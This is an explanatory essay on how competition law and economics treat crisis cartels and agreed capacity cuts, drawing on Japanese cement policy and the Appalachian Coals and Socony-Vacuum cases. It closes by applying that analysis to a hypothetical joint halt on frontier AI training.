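# Crisis cartels: how competition law treats agreed cuts in capacity, and what that implies for a joint halt on frontier AI training

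## What a crisis cartel is and how competition law sorts agreements

A crisis cartel is an agreement among competitors to reduce capacity or output in response to a slump or lasting overcapacity, with or without government permission. For example, an industry might have ten plants but only enough orders for seven. All ten run below capacity and lose money, and each owner wants someone else to close. So the owners meet and decide which three plants will shut. Their agreement may spare them years of losses, but it also sets how much their industry can produce, and competition law treats few kinds of agreement among rivals more harshly.

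Kokkoris, in *Should Crisis Cartels Exist amid Crises?*, suggests that such meetings are most likely in industries with durable, specialised plant and falling consumer demand. A brick kiln, for example, can last forty years and has no other use, so its owner tends to keep firing it through bad years.

### Permitted cartels and unpermitted ones

Economists use the term "crisis cartel" in two senses, both described in *Crisis Cartels* (Vitzilaiou, 2011). In the first, a government permits or fosters a cartel during a severe downturn, or national competition law provides for one. In the second, firms form a cartel during a downturn without permission. The paper gives examples of crises that produced cartels, including in nineteenth-century Germany, Depression-era America, post-war Japan and East Asia in 1998.

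Crisis cartels formed without permission are usually secret. Oxera's *Crisis cartels* (2021), a paper from an economics consultancy, gives two European examples: a French beef cartel that formed when demand fell, and a cartel in cathode ray tubes, the glass tubes inside old televisions, that formed as newer technology displaced them. An unpermitted cartel can also be open. In late 2008 the five strongest fish-farming companies in Greece sent their agreement to the national competition authority and asked for clearance. A minister supported them, but the authority had not given permission and fined them.

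Research is divided on whether slumps encourage secret cartels. In its paper for *Crisis Cartels* (2011), a forum of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the United States government cites research suggesting that they do. When demand is low, a member who undercuts the others wins fewer extra sales, so members have less reason to cheat. Oxera reports theoretical work that reaches the opposite conclusion. The threat of a price war deters cheating, but that threat is weaker when there is little profit to lose. Members also find it harder to tell whether a price has dropped because a rival cheated or because the market is bad. However, a firm that expects to fail without a cartel has less to lose by joining one. The theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger, and actual slumps have both broken up cartels and started them.

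### Capacity, output and the kind of slump

Capacity is the most a plant, firm or industry can produce in a period, and output is what it actually produces. Suppose each of the ten plants can make 100,000 tonnes a year, and buyers want 700,000 tonnes at the going price. The industry's capacity is then a million tonnes a year and its output is 700,000. If the owners close three plants, capacity falls to 700,000 tonnes, but output need not fall. If they keep all ten plants open and limit each to 60,000 tonnes, capacity stays at a million tonnes, output falls to 600,000, and the price rises.

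In *Crisis Cartels*, a conference presentation, Van de Walle de Ghelcke (2012) uses this difference to place agreements on a spectrum. What he calls a pure restructuring agreement is at one end. Firms holding most of the market cut capacity for a limited time, without agreeing on output or prices. The hard-core cartel, which fixes prices, is at the other end. Agreements on output or on who serves which customers fall in between.

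The distinction is less clear than it looks, because capacity limits output once the seven remaining plants are full. If demand recovers to 800,000 tonnes, the closures that seemed harmless will leave buyers 100,000 tonnes short until someone adds capacity, and the owners of the seven plants will collect the higher price in the meantime.

It therefore matters what kind of slump the industry is in. Cyclical overcapacity disappears when the business cycle recovers. Structural overcapacity remains, for example because customers have moved to a substitute or because firms built for growth that never came. Van de Walle de Ghelcke describes a pure restructuring agreement as a response to a structural crisis, not a cyclical one. An agreed closure in a cyclical slump removes capacity that buyers will need when demand recovers.

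The two are hard to tell apart at the time, and owners have a strong incentive to describe a temporary downturn as permanent. Vitzilaiou has a different reason for doubting that the distinction should matter so much. She argues that in a downturn as deep as the one Greece was then in, nobody can presume that market forces alone will clear even cyclical overcapacity. Her article discloses that she represented one of the fish farmers, and her client needed this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

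### Other ways to lose three plants

An industry can shed the same three plants without a cartel, most simply if each of the three owners decides to close based on its own accounts. Because there is no agreement, the law against agreements does not apply, even if all three close in the same month and prices rise afterwards. The owners may not arrange the closures together, even informally.

In bankruptcy, creditors and a court, rather than the owner, decide what happens to a plant. This doesn't reliably remove capacity, because a buyer may get the plant for a fraction of its construction cost and then run it more intensively than before.

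In a merger, one firm buys another and then decides alone which plants to keep. Competition authorities review mergers under separate rules, which include a failing-firm defence. According to Vitzilaiou, this defence lets an authority approve a merger it would otherwise block if the target is failing, no less anticompetitive buyer has made an offer, and the assets would leave the market without the deal. Authorities have accepted the defence only rarely. They still tend to prefer a merger to a crisis cartel, because the merged firm continues to compete with firms outside the deal, whereas an industry-wide cartel can end competition among all firms.

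### How American law sorts agreements

Section 1 of the U.S. *Sherman Act* of 1890 makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff or prosecutor must therefore first show that there was an agreement. Taken literally, the section would outlaw almost any commercial contract, since every contract restrains somebody, but the Supreme Court has long read it to cover only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

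Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements without examining their effects or the reasons for them. Price fixing among competitors is the standard case, and courts normally treat agreements to restrict output or divide up customers the same way. Judges have seen enough of these agreements to presume that they cause harm. The ten owners could not defend themselves by proving that their prices stayed fair or that the industry was dying. The Supreme Court once accepted a joint selling scheme from a distressed industry, in *Appalachian Coals* (1933), and defendants have cited the case ever since.

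Everything else falls under the rule of reason, in which a court weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. The plaintiff first has to show real harm in a market, usually by showing that the parties have the power to raise prices there. The defendants can then offer a benefit, such as a better or cheaper product, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved it by less restrictive means. These cases are long and expensive, and plaintiffs lose many of them, so the court's choice of rule at the outset matters a great deal.

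The choice often depends on whether the restraint is naked, meaning that it serves no wider joint activity of the parties. If three owners pool their money to build one modern plant and close their three old ones as part of the project, a court would probably weigh the harm from the closures against the benefits of the joint venture. If the owners merely agree to close their plants, there is no joint venture whose benefits could offset the harm.

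Other countries draw much the same line. OECD (2025) uses a definition of hard-core cartels that covers agreements among competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets, or set "output restrictions or quotas". The definition excludes agreements reasonably related to a legitimate, efficiency-enhancing integration of the parties' activities, which is roughly the earlier point about joint ventures. It also excludes agreements that a country's own law exempts or mandates, such as government-permitted crisis cartels. All 38 jurisdictions that answered the OECD's survey confirmed that hard-core cartels are illegal there without proof of actual harm to a market. The few authorities that still use exemptions have been using them less.

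### How European law sorts them

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) works in two stages. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements to limit or control production, technical development or investment, so firms cannot easily defend an agreement on capacity by arguing that it leaves this year's output unchanged.

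A restriction by object is an agreement harmful enough by its nature that a competition authority need not prove its effects. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Irish scheme for closing beef-processing plants was a restriction by object. For any other agreement, the authority has to show a restriction by effect, by comparing the market with what it would have been without the agreement.

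The second stage is the exemption in Article 101(3), and the firms that want it carry the burden of proof. They have to meet four conditions, all of them:

1. **Efficiency gains.** The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. Seven full plants may well make a tonne more cheaply than ten part-empty ones.
2. **A fair share for consumers.** Buyers get enough of the gain to make up for what the restriction costs them. Savings that stop at the owners' bank accounts fail here.
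3. **Indispensability.** The firms could not get the gains with a milder restriction. If three plants were about to close anyway, nobody needed the meeting.
4. **Some competition left.** The seven surviving plants still have to fight each other for customers.

A European agreement that restricts competition by object can still, in principle, earn an exemption, whereas an American defendant caught by the per se rule has no equivalent chance to justify the agreement. In practice, few European agreements have qualified. Vitzilaiou reports that the European Commission has been willing to condone agreements only where overcapacity is structural and the firms do nothing beyond jointly reducing it, with no price fixing or quotas. By 2011, according to Oxera, the Commission held that even lasting overcapacity would rarely meet the criteria and that market forces should correct it.

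The Greek fish farming case went through both stages. The farmers had planned to set each company's sales quantities and target price range every week for six months, to bring the price of sea bream back up to at least the average cost of producing it. The Hellenic Competition Commission found that the price term and the quantity term each restricted competition by object. The companies argued that the plan was short and would keep more competitors in business in the long run. The authority found too little evidence for this and held that the plan stabilised prices without any restructuring, so it did not qualify for the exemption.

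### Who enforces the rules, and what a breach costs

In the United States, the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice can bring criminal charges and can also ask a court to forbid an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission brings civil cases. A breach of Section 1 of the Sherman Act is a felony, with current maximum penalties of $100 million for a corporation, and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. Foreign companies count as "persons" under the Act, which also covers agreements about purely foreign trade if they have a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce.

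Prosecutors also use these powers when the economy is weak. In the year to September 2010, soon after the recession ended, the Division filed 60 criminal cases and obtained roughly $550 million in fines, according to the American paper for the OECD. Of the individuals sentenced, 76% went to prison, for an average of 30 months. Sentencing rules take account of a defendant's inability to pay, but not of the state of the economy.

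Private plaintiffs may be the larger threat. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone whose business or property is injured by a violation can sue for three times the actual loss, plus legal costs. They could sue even if the Justice Department chose not to bring a case.

In Europe, the Commission and national authorities both enforce competition law. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It cannot send anyone to prison, though some member states can. Victims can sue for their actual loss, and the agreement is void. Fines can be far below the ceiling. The five Greek companies, for example, paid about €678,000 in total.

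### The agreement this history bears on

A frontier training run produces a new AI model at least as capable as the best existing ones. A developer passes enormous amounts of data through a neural network on many thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and can then sell access to the resulting model. A joint halt would be an agreement among frontier developers to stop, postpone or cap such runs for a period, as some of the 2026 proposals for an industry slowdown would require. Unlike at the meeting of the ten owners, demand is not collapsing, no plant would have to close, and the developers' stated reason would be danger to the public rather than their own losses. But rivals would still be agreeing to hold back products that each would otherwise have made. If an American court treated that as a naked output restriction, it would apply the per se rule without considering the danger.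 In Europe the developers could argue that the halt met the four conditions, but they would have to fit safety under one of them, because none mentions it.

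## Why overbuilt industries shrink slowly, and whether agreement helps

Without an agreement, owners in an overbuilt industry often hold on for years, even if ten plants are losing money and closing three would end the losses. Borders, an American bookshop chain that was losing business to Amazon, began losing money in 2006 and went bankrupt in 2011. According to Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, the chain had 528 superstores in 2005 and still had 511 in 2009.

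Overbuilt industries shrink slowly partly because the cost of building a plant is sunk, meaning that closing the plant doesn't recover it. Suppose a plant earns $9 million a year and costs $8 million to run, and its owner pays $3 million a year on the loan that built it. The owner loses $2 million a year by running the plant but would lose $3 million by closing it, because the loan payments would continue. Running such a plant isn't wasteful, since its output is worth more than the labour and fuel it uses. An owner may even keep a plant that doesn't quite cover its running costs, because closing it means paying for severance, site clean-up and broken supply contracts, and because demand might recover.

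These reasons to wait would apply even to a plant with no competitors. Competition adds another, because when one plant closes, many of its customers go to the plants that stay open. The owner who closes bears the cost and rivals get much of the benefit, so each owner would rather another owner closed a plant instead. Analysts expected Barnes & Noble, for example, to pick up more than half of the business from the stores that Borders closed.

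### The war of attrition

Economists model this standoff as a war of attrition, a contest in which each loss-making firm stays in the market hoping another will leave first. The biologist John Maynard Smith set out the idea in 1974 to explain contests between animals. Decamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti list later uses, including labour strikes and exit from declining industries.

In a simple example, two identical plants compete in a market with room for one. While both stay, each loses $2 million a year. When one leaves, the survivor's position is worth $20 million and the leaver gets nothing. Neither owner can do well with a plan the other can predict. If plant A's owner were certain to quit in year three, plant B's owner would wait, and A's owner would do better to quit today. In the symmetric equilibrium, therefore, each owner quits at random, at a constant yearly rate.

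To find that rate, call it λ and look at one owner's choice over a short stretch of time, dt. Staying costs 2 × dt million. It also brings a chance of λ × dt that the rival quits, which would be worth 20 million. The owner will randomise only if the cost and the expected gain are equal:

20 × λ = 2, so λ = 0.10.

Each owner leaves at a rate of 10% a year, so the combined rate is 20% and the first exit takes five years on average. The two plants together lose $4 million a year, or $20 million over five years, which equals the whole prize. Each owner has an even chance of winning $20 million and expects to lose $10 million along the way, so neither gains anything on average by taking part. The wait varies a lot, with a 37% chance that both plants are still open after five years and a 14% chance after ten.

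A deeper slump shortens the contest but doesn't reduce the owners' joint losses. If each plant loses $4 million a year, each owner leaves at a rate of 20% a year, the first exit comes after two and a half years on average, and joint losses still average $20 million. A bigger prize makes the contest longer and increases the losses. With a $40 million prize and the original annual losses, the contest lasts ten years on average and joint losses average $40 million.

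The result depends on some fragile assumptions. Suppose plant A loses $2 million a year and plant B, which is less efficient, loses $3 million. Each owner must leave at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between staying and leaving, so A leaves at 15% a year and B at 10%. The more efficient plant then has a 60% chance of being the one that closes, which is hard to believe as a forecast. The same game has other equilibria in which one owner expects the other never to leave and so quits at once, with no waste. And the equilibrium with random exits disappears if market conditions fluctuate and the two owners would get different amounts from leaving. The example shows how rivals could lose as much as the prize is worth, but it is no evidence that they usually do.

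*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) presents a model that avoids these problems. Each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's, and either firm may have costs low enough to stay forever. A firm with high costs plans to leave early. So the longer a rival stays, the more likely it is to have low costs, and the less reason the other firm has to keep waiting. This model has only one equilibrium. Takahashi extended it to markets with more than two firms, and there too the firm with the highest costs leaves first.

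Firms lose money while they wait in this version, but waiting sorts them without anyone having to inspect their books. *War of Attrition*, a laboratory study, tested the model with people playing the firms. Over 3,800 contests, exit tended to be efficient, and its timing was reasonably close to the model's predictions. An agreement to close plants would need another way to sort the firms.

### Large firms and small ones

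Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) found in *Exit* that the largest firm leaves first when demand keeps shrinking and the firms differ in size but have the same unit costs.

Reasoning backwards shows why. Suppose a large plant could survive as the only plant in the market until 2035, and a small one, which needs fewer customers to keep it busy, until 2040. The large plant then has to close by 2035. Shortly before that date, the small plant's owner will certainly hold on, because a little more waiting brings five years alone in the market. The large plant's owner knows this and has no reason to pay for those last months of losses. The same reasoning applies to the months before them, and so on back to the day when the two plants first lose money together, so the large plant closes on that day.

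The firms don't fight a war of attrition here, but the wrong plant may close, because the large firm exits first and large plants often have lower costs. Ghemawat and Nalebuff found that strong enough economies of scale can reverse that order, but in their numerical examples the large firm needed a surprisingly big cost advantage to outlast the small one.

Their 1990 sequel, *The Devolution of Declining Industries*, covers firms that can shrink a little at a time. If two firms have equal costs, the larger one cuts first and keeps cutting until it is down to its rival's size, and then both shrink together. The larger firm gains more from a cut because a cut raises the price of everything a firm still sells, and the larger firm has more left to sell. On this account, an overbuilt industry can shed capacity without any agreement, with its largest firms cutting the most.

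### How long American cinemas waited

Takahashi estimated the delay for American cinemas, which lost their audiences to television. In 1950 fewer than one in ten American households had a set, and by 1960 almost nine in ten did. Nearly every cinema had a single screen, so an owner couldn't shrink the business and had to bear the losses or close. Takahashi used trade yearbooks to follow cinemas from 1949 to 1955 in counties that started with ten or fewer. Television spread at different speeds in different counties, so Takahashi could estimate how fast demand was falling in each.

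Takahashi then compared the closures in the fitted model with two hypothetical cases. In one, every owner knows every other owner's costs, and each cinema closes as soon as it stops covering its own costs. In the other, a planner closes cinemas to maximise the combined profits of all the cinemas in the county. On average across the markets with any delay, closures came 2.7 years later than the planner would have chosen. The published version (Takahashi 2015) gives the same figure. In the median market, the delay cost the cinemas 4.9% of their combined profits.

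Like a cartel, the planner closes a cinema that still covers its costs whenever its rivals would gain more than it loses, without counting the effect on filmgoers. Okazaki, Onishi and Wakamori, whose work on cement comes up below, therefore read too much into the result when they cite it as confirmation that strategic delay is socially inefficient. For about 96% of the 2.7-year delay, the cinema was covering its costs and the public could still go to it. Only the remaining 0.1 years, or about five weeks, came from owners running at a loss because they didn't know how long their rivals could last.

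The five-week delay also depends on demand continuing to fall, which makes waiting more costly and reduces the profit from outlasting a rival. When Takahashi simulated the same counties with constant demand, the delay from private information in two-cinema markets rose from 0.15 years to 1.8 years. Wars of attrition should therefore do the most damage where demand has dropped to a new level and stayed there.

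### What an agreement could save, and who would pay

The owners of the two identical plants could agree on the first day that one plant will close and that the owner of the other will pay the closing plant's owner $10 million. Each owner then ends up with $10 million instead of an expected payoff of zero. In its simplest form, the case for coordinated reduction is that closure comes sooner and neither owner loses money waiting. If the plants differ, the owners can also compare costs and close the worse one.

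This leaves out the buyers, who may enjoy low prices during the five years that both plants stay open. Suppose they save $3 million a year in that time, compared with what the survivor will charge. Closing one plant immediately instead of after five years then costs buyers $15 million and gains the owners $20 million, a net gain of $5 million. If buyers were saving $5 million a year, they would lose $25 million, and the agreement would do more harm than good. The owners' accounts look the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is true.

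The owners may also agree to close the wrong plant. Each has a reason to exaggerate how long they could hold out, and doing so in a negotiation doesn't cost them money, as it would in a war of attrition.

### Japan's cement kilns

The most detailed evidence on a coordinated cut comes from Japan's cement industry. Demand weakened after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, but producers kept their kilns, and total capacity rose slightly until 1985. By the late 1970s they were using less than 70% of their capacity. The government let them form short output cartels three times between 1975 and 1983. Prices rose temporarily each time, but producers still kept their kilns. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry then used temporary legislation to make them scrap kilns together. Okazaki, Onishi and Wakamori (2018), in *Excess Capacity and Effectiveness of Policy Interventions*, studied the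 results with plant-level data for 1970 to 1995.

The plan for 1985 called for scrapping 30 million of the industry's 129 million tons of yearly capacity, of which 25 million was already idle. A further round, from December 1988 to March 1991, removed 10.7 million of the remaining 98 million tons, all of it in use.

The ministry and the producers negotiated how much each firm would scrap in 1985, and the cuts ranged from nothing to 46.5% of a firm's capacity. To even out the burden, 22 firms signed an agreement with audits, penalties for scrapping too little, and side payments. A firm received 50 yen per ton of yearly capacity for scrapping an idle kiln and 100 yen for a working one. Each firm contributed to these payments according to its recent share of production and its expected share of the remaining capacity, so firms that expected to stay large paid more.

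The producers finished the 1985 cuts on schedule, after a decade in which they had hardly cut at all. Okazaki and colleagues also found that a producer scrapped less capacity in the year after its rivals had scrapped more, which they take as a sign that firms had been waiting for one another to cut. That would explain the pattern, but so would ordinary competition, since each closure leaves more demand for the other firms. They don't estimate how long the closures would have taken without the policy, so we don't know how much time it saved.

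Cement prices rose during all three output cartels but showed no obvious rise during either round of scrapping. This is the best evidence in the study that cutting capacity can be less harmful than cutting output. Okazaki and colleagues also estimated producers' markups, the gap between price and cost as a share of price, and found no increase.

The markup result is weaker than it looks. Okazaki and colleagues couldn't observe costs, so they inferred them from each firm's share of regional sales and how strongly demand responds to price. In their formula, a firm's markup rises only if its market share does. If all the producers had raised prices together and kept their shares, the formula would have shown higher costs and unchanged markups. The economists also redid the estimates on the assumption that the producers had colluded throughout the period, but this check can't show whether collusion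 increased in 1985 either.

Part of the outcome was luck. After producers closed working kilns in the later round, the remaining ones could only just meet demand while running at almost full capacity. The ministry had approved that round two years into a construction boom. Producers ran short of cement, so they cut exports, imported more, and asked the ministry to release them from their obligations, which it did in May 1991. The ministry had good data and a simple product to regulate, but it still nearly removed too much capacity. Okazaki and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly larger cut would have left demand unmet and could have given the producers power over prices.

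**Which kilns closed.** Okazaki and colleagues measured productivity in three ways and found that producers tended to close their less productive plants, both before and during the policy. They conclude that the policy didn't distort the choice of which plants to close, but their estimates can't rule out a fairly large distortion. When they used labour productivity, the link between low productivity and closure almost disappeared in the 1985 round, though the estimate is too imprecise to show that the link actually weakened.

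Nishiwaki and Kwon (2013), who used the same industry yearbooks, reached a less favourable conclusion. Firms with several plants were more likely to cut capacity at their less efficient ones. But inefficient firms were no more likely to cut than efficient ones, and the pattern of cuts made the industry as a whole substantially less efficient at allocating production. One would expect this if each owner knows which of its own plants is worst and nobody makes the weakest owners cut first. Okazaki and colleagues concede that the policy may have kept some inefficient firms in business.

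They also limit their conclusions to industries that need to shrink, and say the policy would make no sense in a growing one. Frontier AI is growing, so developers who wanted a joint halt could not rely on the efficiency argument made for the cement industry.

### From capacity to prices

Owners who meet to discuss closures have to talk about costs, forecasts and market shares, which they would also need to discuss to fix prices. Japan's 1985 programme deliberately extended cooperation beyond closures. It sorted 23 cement firms into five groups, and each group set up a company for joint sales, shared production and transport. The groups continued after the law that created them was no longer in force.

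Okazaki and colleagues found no sign that collusion followed in cement, but they describe a case in Hawaii where it may have. When demand for flights fell after the September 2001 attacks, the federal transport department temporarily allowed two carriers, Aloha and Hawaiian, to set their capacity jointly. Rene Kamita (2010) found that the two airlines kept prices high while the permission lasted and for another two and a half years, until a new competitor arrived. After the permission ended, they could no longer coordinate openly, but each had learned how the other would behave. In a laboratory study, Kyle Hampton and Katerina Sherstyuk (2012) found that enforceable agreements sped up capacity cuts, which supports the main claim for them. Okazaki and colleagues cite this study alongside Kamita's as evidence that such agreements also encourage collusion.

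One argument is that scrapping could make collusion harder, because a cartel member needs idle plant to punish a cheating rival by flooding the market. If spare capacity holds a secret cartel together, closing it might help buyers. Okazaki and colleagues found no effect of rivals' spare capacity on how much each cement firm produced, once they had accounted for how much the rivals were producing.

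### Mergers and debt

When a firm closes a plant, its rivals gain customers. A merger reduces this problem because the merged firm keeps many of the closed plant's customers. Nishiwaki (2015), in *Horizontal Mergers and Divestment Dynamics in a Sunset Industry*, tested this on mergers among Japanese cement producers and found that the merged firms closed distribution centres more actively. Total welfare rose, but consumers were worse off, so a merger can harm consumers just as a closure agreement can. The usual reason for preferring a merger is that firms outside the deal still compete with the merged firm. That reason doesn't apply in a market with only two plants, because buyers are left with one seller whether one owner buys the other plant and shuts it or pays its owner to shut it.

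Debt can also shorten the contest without any dealings between rivals. *Debt and Creative Destruction* (He and Matvos, 2012) models two firms fighting to survive in a declining industry and finds that a firm with more debt has more reason to leave. In the model, leaving early is good for society but costly for the firm, so firms borrow less than would be best for society. The paper concludes that a government could raise welfare by subsidising corporate debt, which would speed up exit. The government would have to offer the subsidy before the slump, while firms were still deciding how much to borrow.

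## Distress as a defence in the United States: Appalachian Coals and Socony-Vacuum

When American coal producers planned to act together in 1931, they had no law like the one Japan passed so that its cement producers could scrap kilns together, so they had to persuade the courts that the Sherman Act already allowed their plan. The Supreme Court agreed in March 1933, by eight votes to one according to Ballotpedia's *APPALACHIAN COALS, INC., et al. v. UNITED STATES*. Seven years later, it upheld the convictions of oil companies that had made much the same argument.

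### The coal plan

During the First World War, American owners opened so many mines for bituminous coal, the soft coal that railways and power stations burned, that the industry could produce over 700 million tons a year. Demand was under 500 million. An economic recovery probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because some customers were switching to oil, natural gas and water power, and those who stayed with coal needed less of it. Electricity companies, for example, had halved the coal they burned per kilowatt-hour. The U.S. Supreme Court also noted bankrupt producers, closed mines, lower wages, and coal states struggling to collect taxes.

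The way producers sold coal made things worse. A mine can't produce one size of coal without producing others, and most mines had nowhere to store coal. An owner with an order for one size therefore shipped the other sizes by rail without a buyer. The railway charged for cars that stood loaded at their destination, and the charges could soon exceed the value of the coal, so the owner took almost any price. The trade called coal sold this way "distress coal". Some producers also let several agents offer the same coal, so the agents competed with one another to sell it.

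In response, 137 producers in Virginia, West Virginia, Kentucky and Tennessee set up Appalachian Coals, Inc. as their exclusive selling agent. They owned its shares in proportion to their production and agreed to pay it a 10% commission. Its officers would set prices and sell as much of the producers' coal as they could. The company would also advertise coal, research better ways to burn it, and keep records of which buyers paid their bills.

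The plan pooled sales but set no production quota. The producers had concluded that limiting production would be illegal and impractical. They also wanted to sell more coal, because a mine's costs depend on how many days it runs. But if the company couldn't sell everything, it would divide the available orders among the producers on an agreed basis. A producer without storage can't keep mining coal that nobody has ordered, so in a weak market this rule could have worked rather like a quota. The Court mentioned the rule but didn't discuss that possibility.

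The producers agreed to go ahead only if they signed up at least 70% of the region's commercial tonnage, since they thought a smaller group would be ineffective. They set a limit of 80%, because most of them feared that a larger group might unduly restrict competition in local markets, and signed up about 73%. The government sued, and in *United States v. Appalachian Coals* (1932) the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia granted an injunction before the company had sold any coal.

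### Why the Supreme Court let it go ahead

The producers' market share depended on which coal one counted. The U.S. Supreme Court had these figures for 1929:

| Coal counted | Share of the 137 producers |
|---|---|
| All bituminous coal mined east of the Mississippi | 12% |
| The Appalachian territory and the area immediately around it | 54% |
| The same, without mines that produced chiefly for their owners' use | 64% |
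| The same, without the surrounding area either | 74% |

The Court thought the higher figures overstated the producers' power, because customers burned little of the coal near where it was mined. Most of it went north of the Ohio River, where it competed with coal from other fields that cost 35 to 50 cents a ton less to ship. Even within the Appalachian region, other owners' mines could produce almost 83 million tons a year, compared with 87 million for the 137 producers. Much more coal lay undeveloped near existing railways.

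Railways, utilities and other large buyers testified that the plan would not restrain competition. The government objected that these witnesses had interests of their own. This was a fair objection, since the railways also earned money hauling the region's coal, but the government offered no opposing opinion on how the plan would affect prices.

The Court thought the plan harmless mainly because the industry had spare capacity, which had also caused the producers' distress. If the company raised prices, idle mines would reopen and undercut it. An agreement to close those mines would have removed this safeguard, so the ruling offers little support for a cartel that cuts capacity.

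The lower court had found that the plan would end competition among the 137 producers and tend to raise prices. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court that neither effect was enough to make the plan illegal. The producers could have ended the same competition by merging into one large company, and he saw no reason for the law to push them to do so. He also accepted that prices might rise because bad selling practices had stopped, as long as the producers still faced effective competition.

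It was uncertain how long the Appalachian producers would face outside competition. Time's *Good Combination* reported that coal operators in other regions were watching the plan closely. The lower court had heard evidence that, if the plan was upheld, these operators would set up their own selling agencies, each with at least 70% of its district's production. Much of the outside competition that reassured the Supreme Court would then have come from other joint selling agencies, and a few agencies can coordinate more easily than hundreds of mines. The lower court had found no agreement between regions and expected substantial competition to continue, and the Supreme Court did not pursue the matter.

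Nobody had yet tried the plan, so the Court could wait to see its effects. It ordered the case dismissed but told the lower court to keep jurisdiction, so that the government could return if the plan proved to be an undue restraint in practice. Justice McReynolds, the only dissenter, wrote one sentence saying that he agreed with the lower court.

### The gasoline buying programme

The companies convicted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940) were also in an industry with a glut. In 1930 prospectors found the largest oil field then known, in East Texas, and crude oil fell at one point to 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Producers there broke the state's production limits, and refiners turned the illegal "hot" oil into very cheap gasoline. Independent refiners that used legal oil lost money, however efficient they were. They couldn't shut down without risking their oil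 supply and their regular customers, and they had little storage, so they sold their surplus, known as "distress gasoline", for whatever it would bring.

Federal officials were then running an industry code under the National Industrial Recovery Act (NIRA) of 1933. In 1934 they asked Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, to organise committees to end local price wars. Early in 1935 one of these committees estimated that about 17 independent refiners in and around Oklahoma would have 600 to 700 railway tank cars of distress gasoline a month. Each of the major oil companies chose one or more of these refiners as its "dancing partner" and agreed to buy the partner's surplus at the market price.

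The arrangement had no binding contracts and no apparent penalty for dropping out. The secretary of the refiners' trade association surveyed the surplus each month, and a subcommittee found buyers for any surplus that appeared between meetings. A subcommittee member also passed on recommended prices at least five times by early June 1935, and they were higher each time. The majors ran a supporting programme in East Texas to keep cheap gasoline there from lowering prices further north.

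Buying gasoline at the market price doesn't look like a cut in output, and the U.S. Supreme Court found no substantial evidence that the majors had induced the small refiners to produce less. It still had much the same effect:

1. Refiners with no storage and no regular customers would sell at almost any price. Their offers pulled down the spot price, the price of gasoline for immediate delivery.
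2. The majors bought this gasoline before it could reach other buyers on the spot market. Those buyers had to compete for what was left, as if the small refiners had never made the surplus.
3. The majors then had to avoid dumping the gasoline themselves. They could store it, or sell it in place of gasoline they would otherwise have refined. Two companies kept buying even when they had no way to dispose of what they bought.
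4. Most of the majors' contracts with wholesalers tied the price to the spot price, and service stations generally followed it too. A higher spot price therefore raised the price of gasoline that had never been on the spot market.

The third step matters most for output. If the majors had bought the surplus and still sold as much of their own gasoline as before, the supply to drivers would not have fallen, and the higher price would have been hard to sustain.

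The fourth step made the programme cheap. In 1935 the companies that later stood trial bought about 17% of the gasoline sold by 14 independent refiners in the Oklahoma area, or roughly 64 million gallons. At five cents a gallon, that cost about $3.2 million. The defendants sold over 4 billion gallons in the Midwest that year, so a price rise of a quarter of a cent a gallon would have brought them $10 million.

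Between early March and early June 1935, the spot price of a standard grade rose from 4.375 to 5.625 cents, and the average service-station price in 28 Midwestern cities rose from 12.56 to 13.56 cents before tax. Nobody knows how much of this the programme caused. Demand was growing, and a new federal law had just begun to stop hot oil from crossing state lines. No witness at the trial tried to separate the programme's effect from those of the law and rising demand.

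### How the Court answered the oil companies

A jury in Wisconsin convicted the companies of criminal conspiracy. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, 12 companies and five executives remained, with fines of $5,000 per company and $1,000 per executive. An appeals court had ordered a new trial so that a jury could consider whether the restraint was reasonable. William J. Donovan, who represented the oil companies, had also signed the coal producers' *Brief for Appellants* (Lamb, Irvine and colleagues, 1932). He argued that the majors had removed a destructive practice and that prices had then risen to a normal competitive level.

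Justice William O. Douglas wrote the opinion that restored the convictions. He dismissed ruinous competition as an "age-old cry" and gave practical reasons for not allowing it as a defence. To decide whether an agreement had merely restored fair prices, courts would have to determine a fair price in every price-fixing case. That price would go out of date when business conditions changed, and no public body would be there to adjust it. If an industry needed an exception, Congress would have to make it. Other forces had also pushed prices up, but that did not excuse the companies, because it was enough that the programme had contributed.

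The companies had unusually strong evidence of official encouragement. Arnott had told the federal Petroleum Administrative Board about the buying, and a committee appointed by the Secretary of the Interior had urged the Secretary to support it. The companies offered to prove that in May 1935 the Board's chairman had asked Arnott to do the same for refiners in Pennsylvania, and that Arnott's lawyer had told him the officials' original request was "for all practical purposes" a complete protection. But the Secretary had warned Arnott in April 1935 that lasting agreements between suppliers needed formal approval under the Act.

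The companies had never obtained that approval, and they didn't claim formal immunity. They argued instead that the officials' attitude helped show the programme was reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court held that informal approval gives no immunity, even if government employees knew of the programme and "winked at" it. Congress had set a procedure for exempting agreements, and officials could not replace it with private encouragement. Any approval would also have lapsed with the Act in June 1935, but the buying continued into 1936.

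Unlike the oil companies, coal producers had Congress's approval for price controls. The Bituminous Coal Act of 1937 let a federal commission set minimum coal prices, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1940, in another opinion by Douglas. He saw no conflict with Socony-Vacuum, because Congress may authorise price-fixing that private firms may not arrange on their own.

### Footnote 59

Although Douglas found that the programme had raised prices, he wrote in footnote 59 of the opinion that prosecutors need not prove that conspirators had the power to affect prices. An agreement to fix prices is a crime even if it fails or nobody acts on it. He wrote that the law bans all such agreements because of "their actual or potential threat to the central nervous system of the economy".

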